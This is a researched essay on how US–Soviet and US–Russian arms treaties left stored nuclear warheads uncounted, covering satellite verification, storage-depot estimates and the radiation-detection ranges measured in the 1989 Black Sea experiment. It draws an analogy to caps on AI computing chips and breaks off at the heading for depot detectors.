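# Why stored nuclear warheads escaped treaty counts, and whether stored AI chips would too

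## What the treaties counted and which warheads they left out

Between 1972 and 2026 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear forces through a series of arms control agreements. The agreements capped missiles, the silos and submarine tubes that fire them, heavy bombers and, from 1991, the warheads assigned to those weapons. None capped warheads in storage. The two countries together now hold about 10,500 intact warheads, roughly two thirds of which are not deployed. An agreement to cap computing power for artificial intelligence could have a similar gap if a party kept some of its chips in a warehouse instead of a data center.

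### Warheads and the things that carry them

A nuclear warhead is the explosive device, and its delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it to a target. A missile's launcher is the silo, submarine tube or mobile vehicle that fires it. Strategic forces are long-range and consist of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. Shorter-range weapons are called nonstrategic, or tactical.

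One missile may carry several warheads, each inside its own re-entry vehicle, a cone-shaped shell that protects it from heat during re-entry into the atmosphere. Crews can remove warheads from a missile and put them back, so counting missiles gives only an upper bound on the warheads they currently carry. A warhead is deployed if it is on a missile in its launcher, or if a treaty's counting rule assigns it to a bomber. A stored warhead is also intact, but is kept in a bunker or depot, apart from any delivery vehicle.

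Workers assemble American warheads for submarine missiles at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where all US warhead assembly and disassembly happens, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, a survey by analysts at the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). A warhead might then go to the Strategic Weapons Facility Pacific in Washington State, and it is deployed once it is on a missile aboard one of the submarines based nearby. If the navy later decides that the missile should carry fewer warheads, crews remove the warhead and move it into a bunker. It stays in the military stockpile as part of the "hedge", a reserve against technical or geopolitical surprises, and it may go back to sea. Once the military retires it, the Department of Energy takes custody and the warhead waits to be dismantled at Pantex. Most of the warheads at the largest US storage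 site, an underground complex south of Albuquerque, New Mexico, are retired and awaiting dismantlement.

The dismantlement queue moves slowly. The United States took apart an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s, but only 69 in 2023. It took about 15 years to dismantle the 400 warheads of one type, the W84. Dismantlement also leaves some parts intact. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025, since updated to 2026), Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate that the United States still stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads.

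### What each treaty counted

The first agreement counted launchers, which satellites could see, and did not cover warheads. Both sides could therefore enlarge their forces by fitting more warheads to each missile, as Collina pointed out in *Arms Control Today* in 2010. Later treaties gradually came closer to counting warheads themselves. The table combines a summary by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy and research group in Washington, with *The New START Treaty*, a 2022 briefing by the Congressional Research Service.

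| Treaty and year of signing | What it counted | Limit | Where a stored warhead falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | ICBM silos and submarine launch tubes | US: 1,054 silos, up to 710 tubes. USSR: 1,618 silos, up to 950 tubes | No warhead counts, stored or deployed |
| SALT II, 1979 (never in force) | Silos, submarine tubes and heavy bombers | 2,250 for each side | No ceiling on total warheads |
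| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Zero | The ban covers missiles and sets no warhead limit |
| START I, 1991 | Delivery vehicles, with a fixed number of warheads attributed to each type | 1,600 delivery vehicles, 6,000 attributed warheads | The total follows from launchers, whatever the bunkers hold |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Deployed strategic warheads, as each side chose to define them | 1,700 to 2,200 | Outside, except for weapons stored near US bombers |
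| New START, 2010 | Deployed missiles and bombers; all launchers and bombers; re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles, plus one warhead per bomber | 700; 800; 1,550 | Outside once crews take it off the missile |

START I limited warheads, but each side estimated the other's total from its silos, submarine tubes and bombers. It assumed that every operational launcher held a missile, then multiplied by the number of warheads listed for that missile type in a shared database, usually the most the type had carried in a test. Most bombers counted as fewer weapons than they could carry. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 or more weapons. An American bomber with such missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to twenty.

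The Moscow Treaty had no counting rules. The United States chose to include bomber weapons stored near the aircraft at their bases, while Russia left its own out because none were aboard a bomber. The US total under this treaty is the only one in the table that included stored weapons as such.

New START switched to counting the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile. It kept a fixed figure for each bomber, because bomber weapons are normally in storage and inspectors would find none on the aircraft. Collina noted that New START, like START I, did not track or limit warheads once they were removed from deployed launchers.

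New START kept a register of spare missiles but not of the warheads they might later carry. The treaty set no limit on missiles outside launchers, but according to the Congressional Research Service, each one had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number. It had to stay at a declared base, depot, repair plant or similar site, and was supposed to spend no more than 30 days in transit between them. A missile spotted anywhere else put its owner in violation.

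The United States and Russia considered going further. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a START III treaty should address the destruction of strategic warheads, but negotiations were to wait until START II took effect, and it never did. In April 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev limited the New START talks to "strategic offensive arms", which excluded stored warheads. At the signing a year later, Obama said he hoped to address nondeployed weapons next, but no treaty followed.

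### One missile under three treaties

Suppose a missile in a silo carries three warheads, but missiles of its type have flown with eight in tests. Five more warheads that would fit it are stored in a bunker.

Under SALT I it adds one silo to its owner's total and no warheads. Loading the other five would change nothing.

START I would count the missile in this example as one delivery vehicle and eight warheads. Eight happens to be the number of warheads that exist in the example, but the count would be the same if the bunker were empty or held fifty. The owner could lower the count by "downloading", which meant removing a specified number of re-entry vehicles from every ICBM at the base and changing the entry in the database. The removed warheads would then no longer be counted.

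Under New START, the same missile adds one to the total of deployed missiles and bombers, one to the total of launchers and three to the total of warheads. The five warheads in the bunker count toward none of these totals. If crews load them, the missile's warhead count rises from three to eight, which is legal as long as the national warhead total stays within 1,550.

New START therefore counted the warheads on missiles more accurately, but it left out stored warheads that could be loaded later. START I had already counted each missile at its full load, so loading stored warheads onto it would not raise its count. A force of 100 such missiles would count as 800 warheads under START I and 300 under New START, leaving 500 uncounted warheads that could be loaded without building a new missile or silo. Arms controllers call such a rapid move past a limit "breakout". START I's counting was weaker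 for bombers, whose attributed loads fell well short of what they could carry, and for downloaded missiles.

### How many warheads sit in storage

The Russian figures below are for March 2026 and come from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The US figures are for February and come from the same team's American survey.

| Estimated warheads, 2026 | Russia | United States |
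|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,796 | 1,770 |
| Stored, in the military stockpile | 2,604 | 1,930 |
| Retired, intact, awaiting dismantlement | 1,020 | 1,342 |
| Total | 5,420 | 5,042 |

The analysts define "deployed" more broadly than New START did. They include weapons stored at bomber bases, about 200 in Russia and 300 in the United States, because crews could load them quickly. They also include about 100 American tactical bombs at bases in Europe. The last official treaty totals were therefore lower, at 1,549 for Russia in September 2022 and 1,419 for the United States in March 2023.

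The estimate of the American stockpile is reliable because the US government disclosed a total of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. Russia publishes no similar figure. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600, the first such American disclosure in more than three decades. He assigned 2,600 of those to strategic forces and up to 2,000 to shorter-range ones. Kristensen and colleagues give almost the same strategic figure. Most of the uncertainty is about the nonstrategic warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate 1,794, with little confidence, and US intelligence for years gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000. As far as outsiders can tell, Russia keeps all of these warheads in storage, and no treaty ever counted them. Many of the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them also carry conventional weapons, so counting the missiles and aircraft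 does not show how many warheads there are.

The reserve's importance depends on how quickly it can be deployed. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia could in theory increase its deployed force by up to 60 percent by loading stored warheads onto its existing delivery vehicles. That figure comes from a 2023 analysis. By their 2026 numbers, the roughly 810 strategic warheads in Russian storage would add about 45 percent. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, filling the submarines' missiles could take months, and changing the load on every ICBM could take several years. Kristensen and colleagues expect that the United States could also add several hundred warheads to its deployed force.

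### The legal position since February 2026

New START expired on February 5, 2026. The parties had used its only permitted extension in 2021, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. No treaty has since limited the strategic forces of the United States and Russia, deployed or stored. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that the official figures once produced under New START are no longer produced either.

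President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it ended. Accounts of the American response differ slightly. Kristensen and colleagues cite a statement by Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary, rejecting the offer and describing New START as a "bad deal". Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, discussed a press report of a handshake understanding between American and Russian envoys to stay within the limits for six months while talks began. The reported understanding had no verification or agreed definitions, and Lewis thought that in practice each side could do what it wanted. If the understanding existed, it did not lead to talks. On August 5, six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington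 had refused a dialogue in the current conditions. The only remaining commitment is a promise by officials in Moscow, reported by the Congressional Research Service (2026), to respect the central limits as long as the United States does.

President Trump wants a different agreement that includes China. "We'll just do a better agreement," he said days before the expiry (Averre, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, 2026). He raised nuclear weapons with Putin and President Xi Jinping when the three met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. In the two sentences on the subject in their joint declaration, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). They set no limits and no date, and announced no negotiations on cuts. The next day Russia's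 deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If China joined, the omission of stored warheads from treaty counts would be much harder to ignore. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has about 620 warheads, with perhaps 34 at most deployed and nearly all the rest stored away from their launchers. A treaty with New START's rule for missiles would miss almost the whole Chinese arsenal.

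In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, called the Shenzhen promise "useful but woefully insufficient." He noted that the five powers with the oldest arsenals have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He proposed that the same five freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to their existing strategic delivery systems. Such a pledge would restrict the use of stored warheads without requiring anyone to count them.

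## What satellites could see of silos and submarines, and what bunkers hid

Under the SALT agreements, neither side let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. Each monitored the other with its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. A limit was of little use unless these sensors could check it. In *The START Proposal*, a Congressional Research Service report, Lowenthal (1982) wrote that SALT I restricted launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because monitoring capabilities were limited.

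### Counting silos and submarines

Most photographic satellites came no closer to the ground than 130 to 140 km, according to SIPRI. They took their pictures near that lowest point, where the camera caught the most detail, and spent the rest of each orbit higher up, where less air slowed them. A missile silo is a suitable target for a camera at that distance because it is big enough to hold a whole missile, cannot move, and takes a long time to build. *SALT Intelligence* (Odeen, 1973), a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, put the construction period for new Soviet silos at 18 to 24 months.

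A warhead is much smaller than the missile that carries it. The Soviet SS-11 missile had a volume of 69 cubic meters, and the SS-19 that replaced it about 100, according to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a Heritage Foundation paper. When Russia dismantles a warhead, the nuclear materials go into three or four containers, each about 30 cm high and 20 cm across on the inside, according to Handler's *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* (1999). Four containers hold about 40 liters, less than a thousandth of the volume of an SS-11, although a complete warhead is bulkier than its nuclear parts. Workers take American warheads apart indoors, roughly reversing the assembly process, and need between a few days and a few weeks for each one.

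Satellites could count silos well, but a dispute that began in 1973 shows that a silo's purpose was harder to establish. American analysts noticed about 150 extra silos under construction in Soviet missile fields, although SALT I had banned new launchers. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centers, but they looked suspiciously like missile silos, with a cylindrical shape, doors that could be blown off and the kind of suspension used for launchers. Odeen told Kissinger that the CIA was trying to work out whether anything could prove their purpose early in construction. The United States dropped the matter in 1977, after concluding that the silos were serving as control centers. The Heritage Foundation paper raised the concern that they might be convertible, but acknowledged that Moscow was unlikely to have tried to install 150 illegal missiles in plain view.

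Satellites can't see submarines underwater, but they can see them in shipyards and in port. In 1998, by Handler's account, Russia's missile submarines used two areas on the Kola Peninsula and two bases on the Pacific. An analyst can count the submarines and multiply by the number of launch tubes on each. In 1978 critics of SALT I were arguing over just two submarines, because the Soviet Union had 64 modern missile submarines and was allowed 62. The Carter administration replied that the extra submarines had not yet begun sea trials and so did not count.

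Satellites could also show that a launcher was gone. To retire a silo, crews cut its cables and power, blew it up and filled the hole with dirt. They could scrap a submarine, or cut out the section with the missile tubes and weld the rest of the hull together. When the Soviet Union fell behind on dismantling 41 old silos in 1976, it admitted the delay before the United States could complain, and agreed not to start more sea trials of missile submarines until it caught up.

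### The bans on interference and concealment

Satellite counting works only if the other side leaves the satellites alone and does not cover what they photograph. Both SALT agreements therefore protected it. Article XV of the *SALT II Text* (1979) bans interference with the other party's national technical means and "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". An attached understanding bans shelters over missile silos if they impede verification. Each side could encrypt the radio data its missiles sent back during tests, except where this impeded verification.

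The treaty also required some weapons to look different from one another. New or rebuilt launchers for missiles with several warheads had to look different from other launchers. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft that shared a design with a bomber, and it had six months to give them visible differences showing that they could not serve as bombers.

Opinions differed on how well this would work. The summary of Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979) said the United States had "ample" means to detect any violation that would bring a significant military advantage. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit every ambiguity in the treaty and to continue nearly all its concealment practices.

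Neither judgment mattered much for stored warheads, because the ban covered only concealment that impeded verification of "the provisions of the Treaty". No provision limited warheads in a bunker, so hiding them there broke no rule. Article VI applied the limits to arms "in reserve, in storage, or mothballed", but only to launchers, bombers and the ballistic missiles that bombers might carry, so stored bombs did not count even though mothballed bombers did.

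### Estimating warheads from flight tests

A satellite can photograph the lid of a silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile underneath. Lowenthal wrote in 1982 that only physical inspection could settle that number for certain, and he doubted that either side would accept it. SALT II based its warhead counts on flight tests instead. Inspectors eventually looked at the missiles under New START.

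Missile tests are hard to hide. American satellites photographed the launcher beforehand, and radars, including one on Shemya in the Aleutian Islands, tracked whatever the missile released. Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, told the Senate that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could consider it reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of them to build up a database. A country that wanted to put more warheads on a missile would therefore have to test the new load where the other side could watch.

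The *SALT II Text* lists the largest number of re-entry vehicles each type of multiple-warhead missile had flown with, and bans testing or deploying that type with more. The number was seven for the American Minuteman III and ten for the Soviet SS-18. Once one launcher had been tested with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as holding one. The treaty did not add these figures into a national warhead total, but anyone could multiply the tested maximum for each type by the number of missiles.

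The result is a ceiling. In 1982 Lowenthal compared it with the loads that the missiles were reported to carry.

| Missile | Number of missiles | Warheads carried on each | Most tested | Total carried | Total at tested maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 550 | 3 | 7 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (US) | 320 | 9–10 | 14 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (USSR) | 308 | 1, 8 or 10 | 14 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

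For the Minuteman III, the ceiling was more than twice the real number. The United States promised in SALT II to stay at three warheads per missile, but a satellite could not have confirmed that it kept the promise. Lowenthal thought such promises would be harder to accept once both forces were smaller, because a few hundred hidden warheads would then matter more. The gap of 2,200 between the two Minuteman totals is the number of additional warheads the missiles might have carried, whether or not those warheads existed.

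Even the maximum number of warheads shown in tests was open to argument. The treaty credited the SS-18 with ten warheads, which would give a ceiling of 3,080. Lowenthal used 14 because the missile had reportedly performed the maneuvers for releasing that many. To address this, SALT II counted each aiming and releasing maneuver in future tests, whether or not a re-entry vehicle was released.

Lowenthal pointed out that a rule counting every missile at its maximum load also gives the owner an incentive to load that many warheads.

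### Storage sites in satellite photographs

Satellites can find warhead storage sites too. Handler used photographs taken by the American Corona satellites in the 1960s and early 1970s to describe the large Soviet depots run by the defense ministry's nuclear weapons directorate. A typical depot had four to eight bunkers inside a squarish or many-sided fence, two or three kilometers across. Access roads led to the bunkers, a railway usually served the site, and housing and a helicopter pad stood nearby. Handler named 16 such sites in Russia that were thought to still exist in 1998, and for many of them he gave the number of bunkers there around 1970.

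Satellite images do not show what is inside a bunker. A bunker has a roof and often runs into a hillside, and the radiation from a warhead is too weak to detect from orbit. Crews can bring in a warhead by truck or train, and a photograph of the vehicle does not reveal its cargo. *Everything Counts* (Pomper, Alberque and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to control shorter-range weapons, names the size and mobility of warheads as major obstacles to tracking them. Some of what Handler knew about the inside of a depot came from General Eugene Habiger, who was head of US Strategic Command when he entered a bunker near Saratov in June 1998 and found five storage bays.

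The Cuban missile crisis had exposed the problem decades earlier. In October 1962 American photo analysts identified at least five bunkers for nuclear warheads at the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and a separate one at Guanajay. They could measure the bunkers, but Washington was not sure that any warheads had arrived. According to a later Russian account cited by Handler, the Soviet Union had sent 158 warheads, and 134 of them were ashore. Eighty-eight of those were in one depot at Bejucal, near Havana. Even with that account, Handler had difficulty matching the warheads to the bunkers in the American reports.

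Thirty years later, American intelligence knew far more about the sites but still had no inventory. In May 1992 the CIA told Congress that Russia had 30,000 nuclear weapons, plus or minus 5,000. Early the next year it said it had a good understanding of where the weapons were but no complete accounting of how many Russia had.

### What storage space can tell

If analysts know the size of a bunker, they can estimate how many warheads would fit. Handler tried this for all of Russia in 1999 to find out whether the country had room for the warheads that START II would take off its missiles.

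For the large depots, Handler combined the Corona photographs with a Russian newspaper's interview with an army officer identified only as "Valery". The article described six to eight storage facilities with 40 to 50 weapons in each, or 240 (6 × 40) to 400 (8 × 50) warheads per depot. Handler knew of 16 locations, but several were double-sized or had extra space, so he counted the 16 as 20 standard depots. That gives a total of 4,800 (20 × 240) to 8,000 (20 × 400) warheads. He then added the smaller depots run by the armed services.

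| Storage sites in Russia, 1998 | Basis of the estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 national depots | 240–400 warheads each | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| 19 ICBM bases | 4–11 percent of the most warheads deployed at each base around 1990 | 180 | 500 |
| 3 bomber bases | 350–400 each, from START I data | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| 40 other service depots | 100–200 each | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | | 10,030 | 17,700 |

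Handler thought the true capacity might lie between 10,000 and 13,000, because analyses after 1989 suggested that Western intelligence had overestimated the smaller depots.

These figures describe capacity, so at best they give an upper bound on the contents. An empty bunker looks the same from above as a full one, so the lower bound from photographs alone is zero. Handler could not tell whether all 16 large sites were still in use. One bomber base, Mozdok, had probably sent all its weapons elsewhere.

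The upper bound is also uncertain. Read literally, the newspaper article put about a dozen structures at each depot, with six to eight storage facilities in each structure. Even at 40 weapons per facility, that would mean at least 2,880 warheads per depot and 57,600 in the 20 depots, more than the highest figure for the entire Soviet arsenal at its peak. Handler's reading is far more plausible and fits the number of bunkers in the photographs, but the figure of 40 to 50 weapons per bunker still comes from a single anonymous officer.

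Floor space would have been a better basis if analysts could have measured it reliably. American reports on the bunker at Guanajay agreed that it was about 34 meters long, but one gave its width as 18 meters and another as less than 6. Capacity also depends on the type of weapon and how crews store it, so in 1979 the CIA estimated that 23 Soviet storage sites in Eastern Europe could hold anywhere from 2,070 to 3,970 weapons.

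Crews can also store more warheads than a depot's official capacity. By the spring of 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had brought home the last tactical weapons from the other former republics. Two groups of Russian analysts later estimated that depots in the rear held between 118 and 220 percent of their nominal load. Press reports in 1993 said the store at a missile base in Ukraine held six to eight times its permitted number of warheads. From this, Handler estimated the normal capacity of such stores. About 240 warheads had come off the base's missiles, so the permitted number was probably 30 to 40. If the 20 national depots had held twice their nominal load, they could have contained up to 16,000 warheads instead of 8,000.

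An upper bound can still be compared with other evidence. Handler calculated that 24,900 to 26,900 warheads had needed storage in Russia by the end of 1998, before subtracting those dismantled. Official statements implied that Russia was dismantling between 1,000 and 3,000 a year. At 1,000 a year for eight years, 16,900 to 18,900 warheads would remain in storage, enough to match or exceed even the high estimate of capacity. At 2,000 a year, 8,900 to 10,900 would remain, which roughly fits the low estimate. At 3,000 a year, only 900 to 2,900 would remain. The number of bunkers is compatible with all three outcomes, because Russian crews were known to overfill them.

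Handler noted that Russia could resolve the uncertainty by disclosing its dismantlement rate, storage capacity or stockpile size. The United States had already published its own dismantlement rate, which he took as a sign that the number need not be so sensitive.

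## How close a detector must be to find a warhead

Warheads contain radioactive plutonium or uranium, so a radiation detector might tell a full bunker from an empty one where a camera cannot. After the Washington summit of December 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev told American reporters that it was possible to spot nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them. Time's *When In Doubt, Check It Out* asked whether the Soviets had built a satellite that could see through a submarine's hull.

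Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could find a warhead. Valeri Barsukov, the director of a Moscow geochemistry institute, claimed that detectors could do so from kilometers away, according to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011). Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet Space Research Institute, thought this was wrong and worked out the range with a group of American physicists. They got a few tens of meters, as reported in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990).

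### Neutrons and gamma rays

Passive detection records the radiation an object already emits, without firing a beam at it. Only neutrons and gamma rays (high-energy photons) can escape a warhead and travel more than a few meters.

Most of the neutrons come from plutonium-240, an isotope that makes up about 6 percent of ordinary weapon-grade plutonium. Its nuclei sometimes split on their own and release neutrons, which can split other nuclei and release more. Neutrons pass easily through most of the materials around the plutonium, so physicists can estimate how many leave a warhead without knowing much about how it is built. Fetter and colleagues thought the distances they calculated for detecting neutrons from such warheads were probably no more than twice the true distances.

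The number of gamma rays that escape a warhead is harder to predict than the number of neutrons, because it depends much more on the warhead's construction. But each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a detector that measures energy precisely can identify plutonium-239 or uranium-235, whereas a neutron detector usually counts neutrons of all energies together. Identifying the isotope also helps confirm that a declared warhead is real.

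### Distance and background

Radiation spreads out as it travels, so a detector two meters from a warhead receives a quarter as many particles as it would at one meter, and at ten meters it receives a hundredth as many. Under this inverse-square law, if a warhead emits S neutrons per second, the number crossing each square meter per second at distance r is S/(4πr²), since 4πr² is the area of a sphere of that radius.

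The detector also counts neutrons from sources other than the warhead. Cosmic rays produce about 50 per square meter per second at sea level, and more at high altitude and near the poles. The rate can be up to a hundred times higher close to a nuclear reactor.

For a rough idea of the range, Fetter and colleagues calculated the distance at which the warhead's neutrons equal the background, b. They assumed a detector with enough shielding to block most neutrons arriving from other directions. Setting S/(4πr²) equal to b and solving for r gives

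r = √(S / 4πb)

The paper's hypothetical plutonium warhead emits 400,000 neutrons per second. With a background of 50 neutrons per square meter per second, the warhead's neutrons equal the background at about 25 meters, the square root of 400,000 / (4π × 50). The table applies the same arithmetic to other distances.

| Distance | Warhead neutrons per square meter per second | Compared with background |
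|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 318 | 6 times as many |
| 25 m | 51 | About equal |
| 100 m | 3.2 | 6 percent |
| 1 km | 0.03 | 0.06 percent |
| 250 km | 0.0000005 | One hundred-millionth |

The last row is roughly the distance of a satellite. There, a one-square-meter detector would receive about one neutron from the warhead every 23 days, and almost 100 million from the background in the same time. (The neutron background in orbit is different, but the warhead's contribution would be just as small.) Even at the lowest point of a photographic satellite's orbit, the signal would be less than four times as strong.

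Even these figures are too generous, because they leave out the air. A neutron from a warhead travels about 250 meters through air, on average, before something absorbs it. Absorption makes little difference within 100 meters, but the atmosphere above a bunker contains as much air as eight kilometers at sea-level density, so practically no neutrons would reach orbit.

All these distances are for an unshielded warhead containing plutonium, and shielding or a uranium-only design would shorten them.

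Detection over kilometers is more plausible when the detector and the warhead are both in space. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, calculated that a small satellite could identify a thermonuclear weapon in orbit from 4 km away in about a week. Protons trapped in the Earth's inner radiation belt would knock neutrons out of the weapon at about ten times the rate assumed for the plutonium warhead above. No air would block the neutrons, and the detector would use each neutron's direction to reject the background. It would still be expected to detect only five neutrons from the weapon in that week. The belt's protons would not strike a warhead on the ground, which is far below them.

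Inspectors could also fire neutrons or photons at an object and look for radiation from the nuclei they split, a method called active interrogation. This normally makes the distance problem worse. As Huber (2026) explained in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, the beam weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and the response weakens again on the way back, so the signal falls with the fourth power. At twice the distance, it is one sixteenth as strong. Huber's proposal avoids the first loss by using a photon beam narrow enough to stay on a satellite-sized target for about 4 km, but it needs a vacuum. Fetter and colleagues estimated that active interrogation with portable equipment on the ground would have a range of about 10 meters.

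### What longer counting can add

A detector can pick up a signal weaker than the background if the background is steady and the detector counts for long enough. Over a counting time t, the number of neutrons detected from the warhead grows in proportion to t, while random fluctuations in the background count grow only as √t. The ratio of the signal to these fluctuations therefore grows as √t.

Measuring for longer extends a detector's range only slowly. Because the signal weakens with the square of the distance, a gain of √t increases the range only by the fourth root of the measurement time t. Doubling the range takes 16 times as long, and increasing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as long. The range also grows with the fourth root of the detector's area.

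Fetter and colleagues required a signal five standard deviations above the background, which chance alone would produce fewer than three times in ten million. With a detector weighing about 100 kg, they could find the plutonium warhead from about 15 meters in one second, 40 meters in a minute and 110 meters in an hour. If the range kept growing with time in the same way, detection from one kilometer would take most of a year, and detection from 250 km would take about three billion years, even if no air absorbed the radiation.

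In practice the detection range is shorter, because nobody knows the background radiation exactly. An inspector who can predict it only to within 10 percent cannot confirm a signal smaller than 10 percent of the background, however long the detector counts. The signal from the same warhead falls to that level at about 80 meters. Fetter and colleagues therefore described their ranges as theoretical maxima.

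### The Black Sea experiment

On July 5, 1989, scientists had a chance to test these estimates on a real warhead. The Soviet Navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with one nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launcher on its deck, after removing the others. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, organized the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

Sea-launched cruise missiles were then holding up the START talks. The Soviet Union wanted to limit the nuclear ones and said it was possible to verify a limit. The US government replied that the missiles were too small and too easy to store out of sight for verification to work (Fetter and von Hippel, *The Black Sea Experiment*, 1990). The US Navy also refused to let Soviet inspectors aboard its ships or to reveal which of them carried nuclear weapons.

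The longest-range measurement came from Soviet helicopters carrying neutron detectors with a total area of 2.5 square meters. The system was designed to find a single warhead from 100 to 150 meters. The Soviet Navy had flown it past American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, and its developers reported finding nuclear weapons on several of them. For this measurement, one helicopter passed the *Slava* at about 30 meters and another at about 76. The crews divided the ship into ten zones along its length and set an alarm threshold for each, three standard deviations above the expected background. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) gave these results for the zone with the loaded launcher.

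| Neutron counts per second | Pass at about 30 m | Pass at about 76 m |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20.18 | 13.25 |
| Above background | 6.87 | 2.92 |
| Alarm threshold | 2.49 | 2.73 |

The pass at 30 meters clearly detected the warhead in about ten seconds, with a reading almost three times the threshold. The pass at 76 meters only just exceeded the threshold, and part of that reading probably did not come from the warhead. By the inverse-square law, 6.87 counts at 30 meters should fall to about 1.1 at 76 meters. Fetter and von Hippel also estimated the signal at that distance at about one neutron per second. On the 76-meter pass, eight of the other nine zones also read above background, although they contained no warhead.

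The ship itself may be one cause, because cosmic rays that strike a ship and its cargo produce extra neutrons. *Scanning of Vehicles for Nuclear Materials* (2014) calls this the "ship effect". On the closer pass, the reading for one zone without a warhead matched its threshold, and the Soviet team marked that zone "maybe".

The American team placed a germanium detector, which measures gamma-ray energies precisely, on the launcher about 70 cm from the warhead. A KGB officer enforced a ten-minute limit, but the scientists collected about 24 minutes of data by including the setup and calibration periods. The detector recorded 393 gamma rays per second above the warhead and 36 on the empty launcher next to it. On the deck 27 meters away, it recorded 11 per second, almost all background.

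The team identified both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated that they could have done so from about 4 meters above the warhead with ten minutes of counting. In other directions, the estimates ranged from 1.5 to 12 meters, depending on the isotope and how much of the launcher was in the way. Cochran, who led the American team, later wrote that the detector had to be within "a meter or so".

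Fetter and colleagues also calculated the range of a simpler search that looked only for an increase in the total gamma-ray count. With a uniform background, the range would have been 13 to 20 meters. But the background varied by about a factor of two over 30 meters of the ship, and a cautious inspector would have to ignore any increase that small. That cut the range to between 2 and 5 meters, and they noted that neither a bigger detector nor a longer count would extend it.

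A dispute over another Soviet instrument shows how easily background radiation can be mistaken for a warhead. A ship carrying a large array of gamma-ray detectors sailed alongside the *Slava*. In an article translated in JPRS's *USSR* (1991), part of a US government series, Barsukov and two colleagues maintained that the array had reliably detected the warhead from 50 to 60 meters. The Americans concluded from the results that it had detected the *Slava*'s slightly radioactive steel, but not the warhead. Their conclusion fits the other measurements better. A second Soviet device, a gamma-ray telescope on a truck, had reportedly located the warhead from about 12 meters when the ship was in port, but failed to locate it from the shore at Yalta.

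The experiment settled the argument about detection from kilometers away. It also showed that detectors could find a warhead in its normal position on a ship and tell which launcher held it. But conditions were favorable, because the launcher was unshielded and above the deck, and the scientists knew in advance where the warhead was. Belyaev and colleagues acknowledged that they had not considered concealment, and thought that identifying the type of weapon would require a closer inspection.

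Experts also continued to disagree about whether such measurements expose secrets. The American team concluded that its data revealed nothing sensitive about the warhead's design. Russian weapons laboratories disagreed, according to Cochran, and American weapons scientists later inferred some of the warhead's features from the same data.

The American government's other objection was that a navy could leave its warheads ashore until a crisis. Cochran (1989) conceded the point in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* and proposed combining detectors on ships with detectors at the gates of shore bases, and with tags and seals on missile canisters. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships. Both navies did so over about two years, without a treaty or joint verification. Some of the weapons went into storage on land, too far away for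 a detector on a helicopter flying past a ship to find them.

### Detectors at a storage depot

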